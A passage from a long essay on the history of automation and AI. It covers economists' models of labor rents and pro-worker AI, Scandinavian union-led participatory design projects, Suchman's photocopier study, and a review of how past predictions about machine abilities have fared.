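Some leading economists now also treat the direction of automation as a choice. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale give a reason why a firm might choose a machine that makes the economy less productive. Their argument starts with workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because of a union contract. Economists call the extra pay a rent.

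Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the welding for $24 an hour. The firm saves $3 an hour by buying the machine. But the economy spends $24 to free a worker who will produce $20 of output elsewhere, so it loses $4 an hour. Firms gain most by automating the jobs with the largest rents, meaning those whose wages most exceed what the worker could earn elsewhere, and these are often jobs where the worker was not expensive to the economy.

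Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, applied this model to US data from 1980 to 2016. They estimated that automation moved workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives, as in the welder's case. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent in total, but automating these higher-paid jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. They also attributed 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers to automation, with lost rents accounting for about a fifth of automation's share.

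The estimates depend on separating rents from pay for skill, which is hard. Acemoglu and Restrepo used several indirect measures, such as how much pay people lose after a layoff and how rarely they quit. If some of the extra pay rewards skills missing from the data, the waste was smaller than estimated. Even so, the model improves on Noble's account in one respect, by explaining why managers who want control and managers who want profit may choose the same machine. Workers can use their control over production to win higher pay, so reducing that control can also reduce wages.

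Acemoglu has applied similar ideas to AI with the labor economist David Autor and with Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Acemoglu. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) divides technologies into five kinds.

| What the technology does | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Uncertain, since higher output may lower prices |
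| Improves existing machines | Faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Fingertip device for measuring blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |

They think only technologies that create new tasks are clearly good for workers. Numerical control fits two rows of the table, since they list it both among the technologies that automated factory work and among the sources of new skilled jobs before 1980.

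They think the market underinvests in tools that make workers more valuable. Like Noble, they suggest that some managers automate partly to depend less on unions. They also blame AI developers for treating AGI as the field's highest goal, which they call an ideology. But they admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how much is invested in each kind of AI. They argue that AI is better suited to assisting people than to replacing them because it makes mistakes, but this reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

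Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has some evidence that the type of use matters. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of several million American workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The fall came mostly from reduced hiring.

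The researchers then used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI mainly does the task from those where it mainly helps someone do it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but did not show the same decline in the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim this proves that AI caused the decline. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once they allow for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The records also do not show whether employers had a choice, because some tasks may be easier to hand over completely.

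The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker technology in advance. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he points out a tension in the definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it can lower its price. Schools do the same when they teach everyone to read, yet few people would call them bad for workers. This is a strong objection to ranking technologies by their effect on the pay of existing experts, but a weaker one to the narrower policy of removing the incentives that lead firms to buy machines like the one that replaced the welder.

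AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions, which no plan made in Washington can direct. The history of machine tools is a partial counterexample, because the Air Force steered an industry for a decade by paying for what it wanted. But it was buying aircraft parts, and neither its officers nor the managers who bought the machines foresaw how much skill the operators would still need.

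## Participatory design and building tools instead of replacements

The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace proposed new products but could not get the company to make them. Unions in Norway and Sweden had more power, and in the 1970s some of them began using it to influence the computer systems their members would work with. Participatory design, in which designers and future users develop a system together, grew out of these efforts.

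### The Norwegian metalworkers

Kristen Nygaard went to the unions because he was worried about the effects of his own invention. He and Ole-Johan Dahl had designed Simula, a programming language for simulating organizations and factories, at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo. Companies began using it to plan production in 1965. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls that the results tended to make employees' work worse, because the analysts shared Frederick Taylor's view of management. He wanted the analysts to work out the best use of labor and equipment from both the employees' and management's points of view, and to give both answers to both sides. He knew that the companies would refuse, so in 1967 he offered to help the unions build their own expertise.

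In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to apply for public research money. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna 2009) describes how the employers' association tried to move the project to an institute whose researchers it considered less radical. The union refused, and work began in Oslo in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo 1975) calls the project the first major one in Norway that a union conducted without employers.

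Nygaard first planned to study the planning systems at four companies, interview union members and write guidelines. That summer he realized that this would inform two researchers and produce reports that nobody might read. The project's steering committee then agreed that only what the unions did because of the project would count as results. Each local union chose its own problems, and the researchers became its consultants. About 120 people had taken part by the spring of 1973. One local union got a production control system changed in several important ways. Another evaluated a new control system at the Kongsberg weapons factory, in the town where Noble found machine operators editing their own programs.

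In 1974 Nygaard helped the union at the tire manufacturer Viking-Askim negotiate what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. A national agreement followed in April 1975. Managers had to tell employees' representatives about new computer systems in language that nonspecialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect, and give them access to the documentation. Workers could also elect "data shop stewards" to deal with computer questions, and Nygaard later counted about 2,000 of them. A 1977 law went further, requiring every enterprise in Norway to let workers take part in designing its planning and control systems. University of Oslo (2022) teaching slides trace section 4-2 of today's Working Environment Act to this work.

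These rules gave workers information and a voice, but they did not make employers and employees equal. A Swedish law of 1977 had the same limit. It required employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes, but the employer decided if the two sides could not agree.

### Orders from a computer in Örebro

The Swedish project DEMOS (1975–79) worked with unions at a newspaper, a locomotive repair shop, a metal factory and a department store. Pelle Ehn, one of its researchers, explains in *Scandinavian Design* that the State Railway wanted to install a planning system called ISA-KLAR at the repair shop in Örebro. The system would split each repair into small steps and issue them as orders. A worker would receive orders to get tools A and B, go to the carriage, crawl into position and remove the cotter pin. Braverman had described the same separation of planning a job from doing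 it.

Managers put union representatives on their project groups, but the groups discussed technical details and never asked who should plan the repairs. After two years the union set up its own investigation, with 14 members. It first asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings in the system, but they and the workers agreed that the loss of skill mattered more. Management accepted the union's demand to stop ISA-KLAR until the two sides had an agreement. Repair workers then did most of the work of designing an alternative, in which teams would plan their own work and handle every stage from dismantling to final installation. A technical specialist who checked their proposals asked for only minor changes.

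Ehn concluded that a union needs its own independent investigation before it can usefully sit on management's committees. The Örebro case supports this, since the same union had little influence before its investigation and a good deal afterward. But a later evaluation also credited a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organization largely matched the union's. A less sympathetic director might have used the employer's legal right to decide.

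### Cardboard computers

DEMOS showed that unions could reject a system or change how people used it, but they still had to choose from what manufacturers sold. UTOPIA (1981–85) therefore tried to design new technology. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started it with researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus, and Ehn led it. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), about fifteen people took part. They worked on page make-up, the arrangement of text, headlines and pictures on a newspaper page, which typographers did with a knife and paste.

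The researchers began in the usual way, by interviewing the typographers and drawing diagrams of their work. Ehn (1992), in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action*, admits that this was not very successful. A typographer could say which tools he used and in what order, but not how to handle the knife or what made a page look balanced. Ehn compares this to the difference between knowing the height of Mont Blanc and knowing how a clarinet sounds. Dreyfus had made a similar point about experts, and Ehn drew on his work.

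From 1982 the group used mock-ups, which are full-size imitations of equipment that does not exist yet. The method worked roughly like this:

1. Researchers and typographers visited workplaces, laboratories and trade shows together, so that each side learned something of the other's trade.
2. They built a workstation from cheap materials, with slides or drawings for the screen, paper menus and a wooden mouse.
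3. A typographer sat down and made up a page as if the equipment worked.
4. He said what was wrong or showed it. He could explain that the screen had to be large enough for a full spread, and demonstrate what he meant by cropping a picture.
5. The researchers explained the technical limits, for example that large, sharp screens were very expensive, and built these limits into the mock-up.
6. The group turned what it had learned into a specification for a manufacturer.

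One mock-up was an empty cardboard box labeled "desktop laser printer". Such printers existed only in research laboratories in 1982, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could discuss where the printer should stand and when they would use it.

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in his paper on program correctness that a specification leaves out whatever its author did not think of. Mock-ups help with this problem because a typographer who uses one to lay out a page notices many of the omissions, and correcting cardboard takes very little time or money. The method depends on having people who already know the work, so it could not have helped the designers of missile defense. It also reveals little about whether the finished machine will be fast or reliable, since a mock-up has no working parts.

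### What became of the product

The UTOPIA group gave its specification to Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, which developed a system called TIPS. Several newspapers tested it, and *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes a pilot installation of its image-processing part in real production at the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet. Then Liber ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing, and the complete system never reached the market.

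Ehn blames the limited resources of small countries rather than the method. He may be right, but the project still lacks evidence that a tool designed this way could compete with one designed for employers. The specification was more useful in bargaining, where unions used it to decide what to demand of any new system. Göransdotter (2024) reports that the project printed 45,000 copies of its final report. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But strong unions might have achieved this without UTOPIA.

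The most serious criticism is that UTOPIA protected one group of workers at the expense of others. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, point to the typists, mostly women, who keyed in what journalists had written on typewriters. Another report from the project had discussed how new technology could give the typists some of the typographers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of this in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. Göransdotter adds that employers wanted layout tools that almost anyone could use, while the union wanted tools for experts, a demand that effectively shut unskilled workers out of the trade.

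Gans's doubt about pro-worker AI applies here too, since a tool that requires expertise keeps experts valuable partly by keeping other people out. Desktop publishing programs soon let office workers lay out pages on small computers, and many of them benefited. UTOPIA's defenders can answer that the typographers' skill also produced better newspapers. Ehn conceded that focusing on traditional skills could hinder really revolutionary designs, though he thought few designs were revolutionary.

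### Winograd and Flores: computers as tools for conversation

Terry Winograd, whose program about blocks on a table had impressed Lighthill, came to a similar view of design from inside AI research. He wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. They argued that programs like Winograd's did not understand language and that researchers should stop trying to build machines that imitate understanding. They wanted designers to ask instead what people do together and how computers could help them do it.

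Winograd and Flores took their account of tools from Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering does not think about the hammer until it slips or breaks. They called such interruptions breakdowns, and thought designers should anticipate them and help people recover. A writer using a word processor, for example, should be able to think about the sentence rather than the program, and to see what to do next when something goes wrong.

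Winograd and Flores took their account of language from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had pointed out that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I'll send it by Friday" is making a promise that others can hold them to. Winograd and Flores thought a computer could not make such commitments because it could not be responsible for them, but it could keep track of the ones people made to each other. Flores's company sold a program for this, the Coordinator. A person sending a message marked it as a request or an offer, for example, and the program suggested suitable replies to the recipient, such as promising, declining or making a counteroffer. It then kept a list of what each person had promised and when it was due.

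The Coordinator used very little AI and did something that people could check. But Suchman objected in her 1994 essay *Do Categories Have Politics?* that making people label their messages was a way of disciplining them. An employee may have good reasons for leaving a request vague, and a manager can use a list of overdue promises against the person who made them. Winograd replied that large organizations need shared categories to coordinate work. Both points seem right, and the Scandinavian projects suggest that it matters most whether the employees who must use the categories helped to choose them.

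Winograd and Flores argued for a change of direction partly because they thought computers could not understand language, so a machine that handles language well weakens that part of their case. Their advice about tools does not depend on that argument, because someone can want a word processor that lets them write without having to think about the software, whatever computers can understand.

### Two people and a photocopier

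Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC and a founding member of CPSR, studied how people interact with machines designed to follow their actions. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she observed people using a computerized help system that an AI researcher at PARC had designed for a large photocopier. The system asked what copies the user wanted, chose a plan for making them and displayed the instructions one at a time, moving to the next when its sensors detected that the user had finished a step.

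Suchman filmed people who had not used the machine before. They worked in pairs, so they talked about what they were doing. She set out each session in four columns:

| The users | | The machine | |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they said and did that the machine could not detect | What they did that it could detect | What it displayed or did | The designer's reason for this |

The second column had little in it, because the machine registered only events such as button presses and the opening of a cover. It could not detect users wondering aloud what an instruction meant or looking at the wrong part of the copier.

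Sometimes the users thought they had made a mistake when they hadn't. If the machine showed the same instruction twice, they could not tell whether to repeat the step for the next page or to correct what they had just done. A human helper who repeats an instruction makes clear which is meant, or notices the confusion and explains. At other times the users did make a mistake, but the sensors registered it as a correct step. The machine went on to the next instruction, and the users found the problem only later.

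The help system was based on the standard AI view that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. Suchman concluded that people use plans while acting, but that plans do not determine what they do. Her example was a canoeist who studies a stretch of rapids and decides to keep left and pass between two rocks. The plan helps put the canoe in a good position, but once in the water the canoeist responds to the current. So even with a perfect copy of the plan, a machine could not work out from it what the person was doing.

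The sessions are good evidence about that help system, but they can't show that no machine could do better. Adding cameras and microphones would move many actions from the first column to the second. Herbert Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera argued in *Situated Action* (1993) that symbolic programs could already respond to changing surroundings, so Suchman's findings did not require a new theory. Either way, watching a few people struggle with a machine shows designers what it fails to detect, as the typographers' mock-ups did before anyone had built one. The method also makes it harder to blame careless users, since one of the two people struggling with a Xerox copier in an earlier film of Suchman's was Allen Newell.

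### From bargaining to consultation

Suchman and Winograd took an interest in the Scandinavian projects, and CPSR brought the projects' ideas to an American audience. CPSR held participatory design conferences every two years from 1990 and published the 1994 paper in which Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticized UTOPIA. But most American employees had no union. They took part in design only as long as their managers allowed it, and a company could answer objections by threatening to move.

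Bjerknes and Bratteteig give three reasons for involving users: users' knowledge improves the system, users form realistic expectations of it and resist it less, and users have a right to influence decisions about their work. An employer can accept the first two reasons without giving up any power. In Bjerknes and Bratteteig's view, research from the mid-1980s onward concentrated on techniques for working with users and left democracy to the conscience of each system developer, who had no organization to turn to in a conflict. They think the Norwegian metalworkers' project succeeded because it combined local action with national agreements and laws.

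Participatory design spread as its politics faded. In 2000 Bødker and colleagues wrote that most developers paid at least "lip service" to involving users early. In the early 1980s the unions were strong and won new laws, but the work itself hardly became more rewarding. Bødker and colleagues found it ironic that by 2000, when the unions were weaker, managers had adopted much of what the unions had wanted because it raised productivity. This suggests that participation lasts where it is profitable for employers, and that employees have no protection where it isn't.

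The projects also stayed small. Lundin doubts that UTOPIA would have happened without state agencies, a state-owned supplier and friendly newspapers. Ehn found that most users thought design meetings were boring, and some stopped coming. The Florence project (1984–87), which designed systems for nurses in Norway, did better in one respect, because a hospital kept using its pilot system after the project ended. But its designers had fitted the system to particular wards, so it was hard to use elsewhere.

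Sweden's confederation of white-collar unions, TCO, reached far more people by setting standards for computer screens and certifying those that met them. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people had equipment with its label, and most did not know that a union had issued it. Such a label could set a minimum standard for everyone, though it could not help typographers lay out a page.

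### Participation in AI design

AI developers have taken up the method again, mostly in its weaker form. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that developers usually consulted people about limited aspects of a system and seldom let them decide what it was for or whether to build it. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, warns that developers can use such consultation to make a system look legitimate. It adds that many people already take part in AI without choosing to, for example by labeling pictures to prove to a website that they are human.

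Some projects have given participants more influence. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organizations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation arrived, the models ranked the possible recipients and a voting rule combined the rankings into a recommendation. The participants thought this was fairer, and the food was distributed more equitably. As in UTOPIA, people could express judgments they would have found hard to write as rules. But the charity wanted their help and had little reason to oppose them, so the study does not show what happens when interests conflict.

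Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried participation on a larger scale in 2023. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot's behavior and vote on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well on language and math tests.

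This was many times the number of people in UTOPIA, but each had much less influence. The participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but Anthropic decided what to build and how to turn their statements into training material. They also had no agreement to invoke if the company ignored them. Norwegian employees do have such agreements, and one of the cases in FEPS's *Algorithmic governance in Norway* (2024) covers unions and their agreements in the news industry.

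## How the predictions about what machines cannot do have fared

Workers can reasonably ask for a say in a machine's design whatever the machine can do. But somebody can refute the claim that machines cannot do a task by building one that does it. Between 1957 and 1983, people on both sides of the dispute wrote down their expectations, often precisely enough to check.

Bar-Hillel made the strongest claim about what machines could not do. In 1960 he argued that no program could work out what *pen* means in "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel (1962) went further in *The Future of Machine Translation*, saying that automatic translation would never come close to the work of a good human translator, even for scientific papers. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, was one of the most confident builders. Dreyfus quotes Gelernter's 1960 forecast that machines would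 soon be proving theorems in number theory.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Not by 1967; AI proved several in 2026 |
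| Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 a computer will write music that critics regard "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Not by 1967; AI songs have since topped charts, though that measures popularity rather than critics' opinion |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | Has not happened; programs are one kind of theory among several |
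| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "In a visible future" machines' range will be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | Not yet, though much closer by 2026 |
| Gelernter, 1960 | "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence" | Not by 1963 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer to determine" the meaning of *pen* | Wrong; language models do it |
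| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | The quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators" | Wrong for ordinary prose; people still check texts where mistakes are costly |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Everyday language and other informal activities are "totally intractable" for digital computers | Wrong about language |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess, go and difficult proofs are "amenable to only a small extent" | Wrong about all three |
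| Lighthill, 1972 | "it is unrealistic to expect highly generalised systems" that learn and use a large body of knowledge "in the 20th century" | Right |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Robots' coordination of hand and eye "seems to hold out negligible hope of approaching human levels of achievement" | Still largely true outside places arranged for robots |
| Weizenbaum, 1983 | "the prospects for anything like full success for the Japanese project are very dim" | Right; the Fifth Generation project ended without machines that understood or judged as people do |
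| Weizenbaum, 1983 | Simon and Newell's ambition "remains as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago" | Increasingly hard to defend |

Simon and Newell expected their predictions to come true within ten years, but chess alone took forty. Critics who said that machines would never do something did worse, because any later invention could prove them wrong. Lighthill did best because he declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. His report, which Chilton Computing reproduces, mentions letters from respected scientists who thought that all-purpose machine intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He was right to disbelieve them. He also wrote that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", which was true in 1972 but is no guide to what came later.

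### Chess and the 700,000 games

People still argue about what Dreyfus predicted for chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, his long-time opponent, told the BBC in 2017 that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the record and found no such statement. Dreyfus had written that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess. The day after Deep Blue won, Dreyfus said on television that he had said so from the beginning.

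This defends his principle better than his forecast. He also wrote in 1965 that, with programs that skip unpromising moves, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He called this only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. But no machine can do that, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. The practical objection was therefore the important one, and it proved wrong.

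Martin and Williams also explain why the prediction failed. Dreyfus had considered three ways for a machine to play: calculating every line to the end, using a formula that gives the winning move (as exists for the matchstick game nim), and searching selectively with rules of thumb. Deep Blue searched selectively, but it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of those games came up, the program checked which move the player had chosen, how strong the player was and who won. It gave a bonus to moves with good records, and sometimes played one without calculating.

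Martin and Williams call the stored games the crucial factor. That seems too strong, because old games help only until play leaves familiar positions. But the technique does avoid the difficulty Dreyfus raised, that masters could not put their skill into rules, because the program used the moves themselves. Go, which Dreyfus classed with chess, followed the same pattern in 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned from human games and from playing itself, beat one of the world's best players.

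### Translation without a list of facts

Bar-Hillel considered whether machines might learn to translate, but called such ideas premature at best and the most reckless kind of fantasy at worst. Programs produced by machine learning later proved him wrong.

Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, use an example much like his to compare four methods: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A translator into French has to decide whether *duck* means the bird (*canard*) or the movement (*se baisser*).

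- *Hand-written rules.* The program works out the grammar of each sentence by itself, finds two possible readings, and may settle on the commoner one, the bird.
- *Stored examples.* The program looks for similar sentences that people have already translated and joins the pieces. It may choose the movement but produce bad French.
- *Statistics.* The program counts how words go together in a large collection of translations. If *football* is nearby, it might give the movement a probability of 0.9 and the bird 0.1.
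- *A language model.* The program is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text, mostly by predicting the next word.

Bar-Hillel's 1960 objection that neighboring words can mislead still applies to the statistical method. If the second sentence were "The football had frightened it," *football* would still be nearby, but *duck* would mean the bird.

Language models use a method called attention to handle context. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. When the model is about to write the French for *duck*, it compares the query at that point with the keys of the words it has read. The better a word's key matches, the more its value counts in an average, which influences the next word. The words *afraid* and *hitting* might count heavily in the original example, and the word *it* might count heavily in the altered one.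 Training adjusts the network until its predictions improve, without anyone writing a rule that frightened people duck.

Today's chatbots read Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, but linguists have discussed it since 1960 and the models have probably seen their explanations, so comparisons of whole translations are better evidence. Centrone and colleagues report that older networks built for translation often beat ChatGPT on short and medium-length texts, while ChatGPT did better on long ones. This could be because language models are especially good at using context, though other differences between the systems could also explain it.

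Bar-Hillel's economic argument now favors machine translation. He supposed that a translator needs two hours for a page, and that 100 scientists then read it in six minutes each. If a clumsy machine version takes them twelve minutes each, they lose ten hours in total to save the translator two. But two hours divided among 100 readers is 1.2 minutes each, so a machine version that adds less than that saves time overall. Bar-Hillel himself said that everything depended on quality.

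### What "understanding" usually means

Weizenbaum's forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional. In The New York Review of Books, he conceded that by Simon and Newell's standards little remained to be done. He thought the prospects were dim only if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In friendly conversation, an ordinary person asks a chatbot questions and accepts the answers much as they would a knowledgeable human's. Millions of people do this daily, and in that sense the machines have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. Under aggressive probing, an expert looks for missing abilities, and Rapaport thinks the machines still fail. He adds that their answers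 are not trustworthy.

Weizenbaum would have given little weight to friendly conversation as evidence of understanding, and rightly, since people had confided in ELIZA too. But ELIZA could not have translated a page or found a fault in a contract. A machine that can do these things has some of what people ordinarily mean by understanding, even if it lacks other parts of it.

### The mathematics of 2026

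In the 1960s the distinguished cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Dreyfus looked it up and found that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. The episode is a good reason to ask whether a machine's result is new and who would be able to tell.

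The results of 2026 pass that check. As late as September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper (reprinted in Willison 2025). About eight months later, he reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem, which specialists had worked on for decades, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane.

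By October Aaronson was calling the run of results "The Mathocalypse". His post of that name discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from OpenAI. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, computing an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard one is hopelessly slow. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the AI had invented an entirely new construction. The proof also exists in a version that the program Lean can check line by line, so it can be verified without trusting the AI.

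*On hope* (Aaronson, 2026) describes commenters who insisted that AI had not solved Erdős's problem and accused Aaronson of working for AI companies. Professional mathematicians have moved on to practical questions. Planet Musings (2026) includes recommendations from a Harvard meeting where 32 of them discussed how to evaluate research and work with AI laboratories.

Dreyfus had put difficult proofs among the tasks that need human intuition as well as calculation. Simon had forecast that a machine would "discover and prove" a theorem, and a strict reader could still object that people posed these problems. But mathematicians also get credit for a discovery when they solve a famous problem that someone else posed.

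### Where machines still fall short

Simon's wider forecast, that machines would handle the whole range of problems people work on, has not come true. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". Agents still fall short on most projects, but the score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, so it is a poor basis for claims about permanent limits.

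The index covers only work that people do at a computer. AI has advanced more slowly at physical work. Lighthill noted in 1972 that engineers found it very hard to give a robot even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. Some AI systems now drive cars, and factory robots are fast and precise where engineers control the surroundings. But no robot on sale can take over ordinary housework from a person.

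Language models also make mistakes that people rarely make. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, collects examples in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, whose title refers to the uneven abilities of these systems. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the plain versions. Those models are now out of date, so the scores may not hold, but Mitchell says that such failures have persisted as models improved.

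This is close to what Dreyfus meant when he said that machines would not know which facts matter. Mitchell also describes a 2018 paper about a network that learned to recognize skin cancer from photographs. The network tended to call a mark malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors more often photograph dangerous marks beside one. Dreyfus told a similar story about a network that detected shadows instead of tanks, though that one was probably a legend.

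### Right about rules, wrong about bodies?

The record supports Dreyfus's diagnosis of symbolic AI. He said that nobody could write down human understanding as rules, and decades of work on rules did not produce a program that could hold an ordinary conversation. Neural networks that learned from examples eventually could. In 1965 Dreyfus quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", which is a good description of a neural network. Dreyfus thought only Shannon had seen how serious the problem was.

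Dreyfus's remedy has done less well. In 1965 he thought researchers could do "nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent" until nondigital machines arrived. Neural networks run on digital computers, and language models lack the body and needs that he later thought an intelligent machine must have.

Centrone and colleagues conclude that the success of language models casts doubt on Dreyfus's critique, at least judging by behavior. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, think that hybrid systems, which combine learned networks with explicit symbols and rules, are coming closer to disproving him. In machine-checked proofs, for example, a network finds the argument and a rule-following program verifies it. Rapaport adds that nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that any essential part of thinking, except perhaps conscious experience,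 is beyond computation.

Dreyfus's defenders have two replies. Martin and Williams develop one from Deep Blue's stored games. They regard the games as a store of intelligence from people who had learned in the human way, and they see ChatGPT's training text similarly. They therefore prefer to think of the machine as working in partnership with the people who wrote the text and the people who ask the questions. On this view, language models do not show that understanding is possible without a body, because the people who wrote their training text all had bodies.

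The companies' later training supports the same reply. Workers pick the best of several answers from a model, and the company trains the model on their choices. In the 1980s the Dreyfus brothers said that a network might have to share human needs and emotions to see the resemblances that people find appropriate. Chatbots learned many of these resemblances from people who had those needs and emotions and could say which answer they preferred.

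This supports part of the remedy, since it suggests that human needs have to enter the system somehow. It does not support Dreyfus's claim that the machine must have those needs itself. The Unique Games proof also shows that a network can go well beyond the records it learned from, at least where the rules are exact and a checker can flag its errors.

Mitchell makes the other reply, arguing that people seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences, while a language model has no body, no self and no desires of its own. That would explain why its abilities are so uneven. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, appears on both sides of her account. In 2023 he said that a network learning to predict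 text was learning about the world and about people's hopes and motives, but in 2025 he said that these models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

The models' uneven abilities show that they differ from people, but do not show that the difference comes from lacking a body. Too little training on unusual cases, or tests that reward a model for guessing, would also produce uneven abilities.

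### An experiment that could decide

More successes and failures like those so far will not settle the dispute, because each side can explain both. If a robot cannot fix a leaking pipe in an old house, Dreyfus's defenders can blame its lack of human experience, and their opponents can say that plumbers have left too few records for a machine to learn from. The typographers in the UTOPIA project could not describe how they handled a knife, so a machine could not have learned the skill from anything they wrote.

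A fairer test would compare two systems with the same design and amount of training. One would learn only from text, pictures and recordings. The other would spend part of its training controlling a robot that had to look after itself, for example by finding power and avoiding damage. Researchers would then give both systems new problems that involve nothing physical, such as deciding whether a promise still binds someone after circumstances change, or working out what a guest means by an odd remark at dinner. They would reword each problem and add irrelevant details, as the Apple researchers did, and give the same versions to people.

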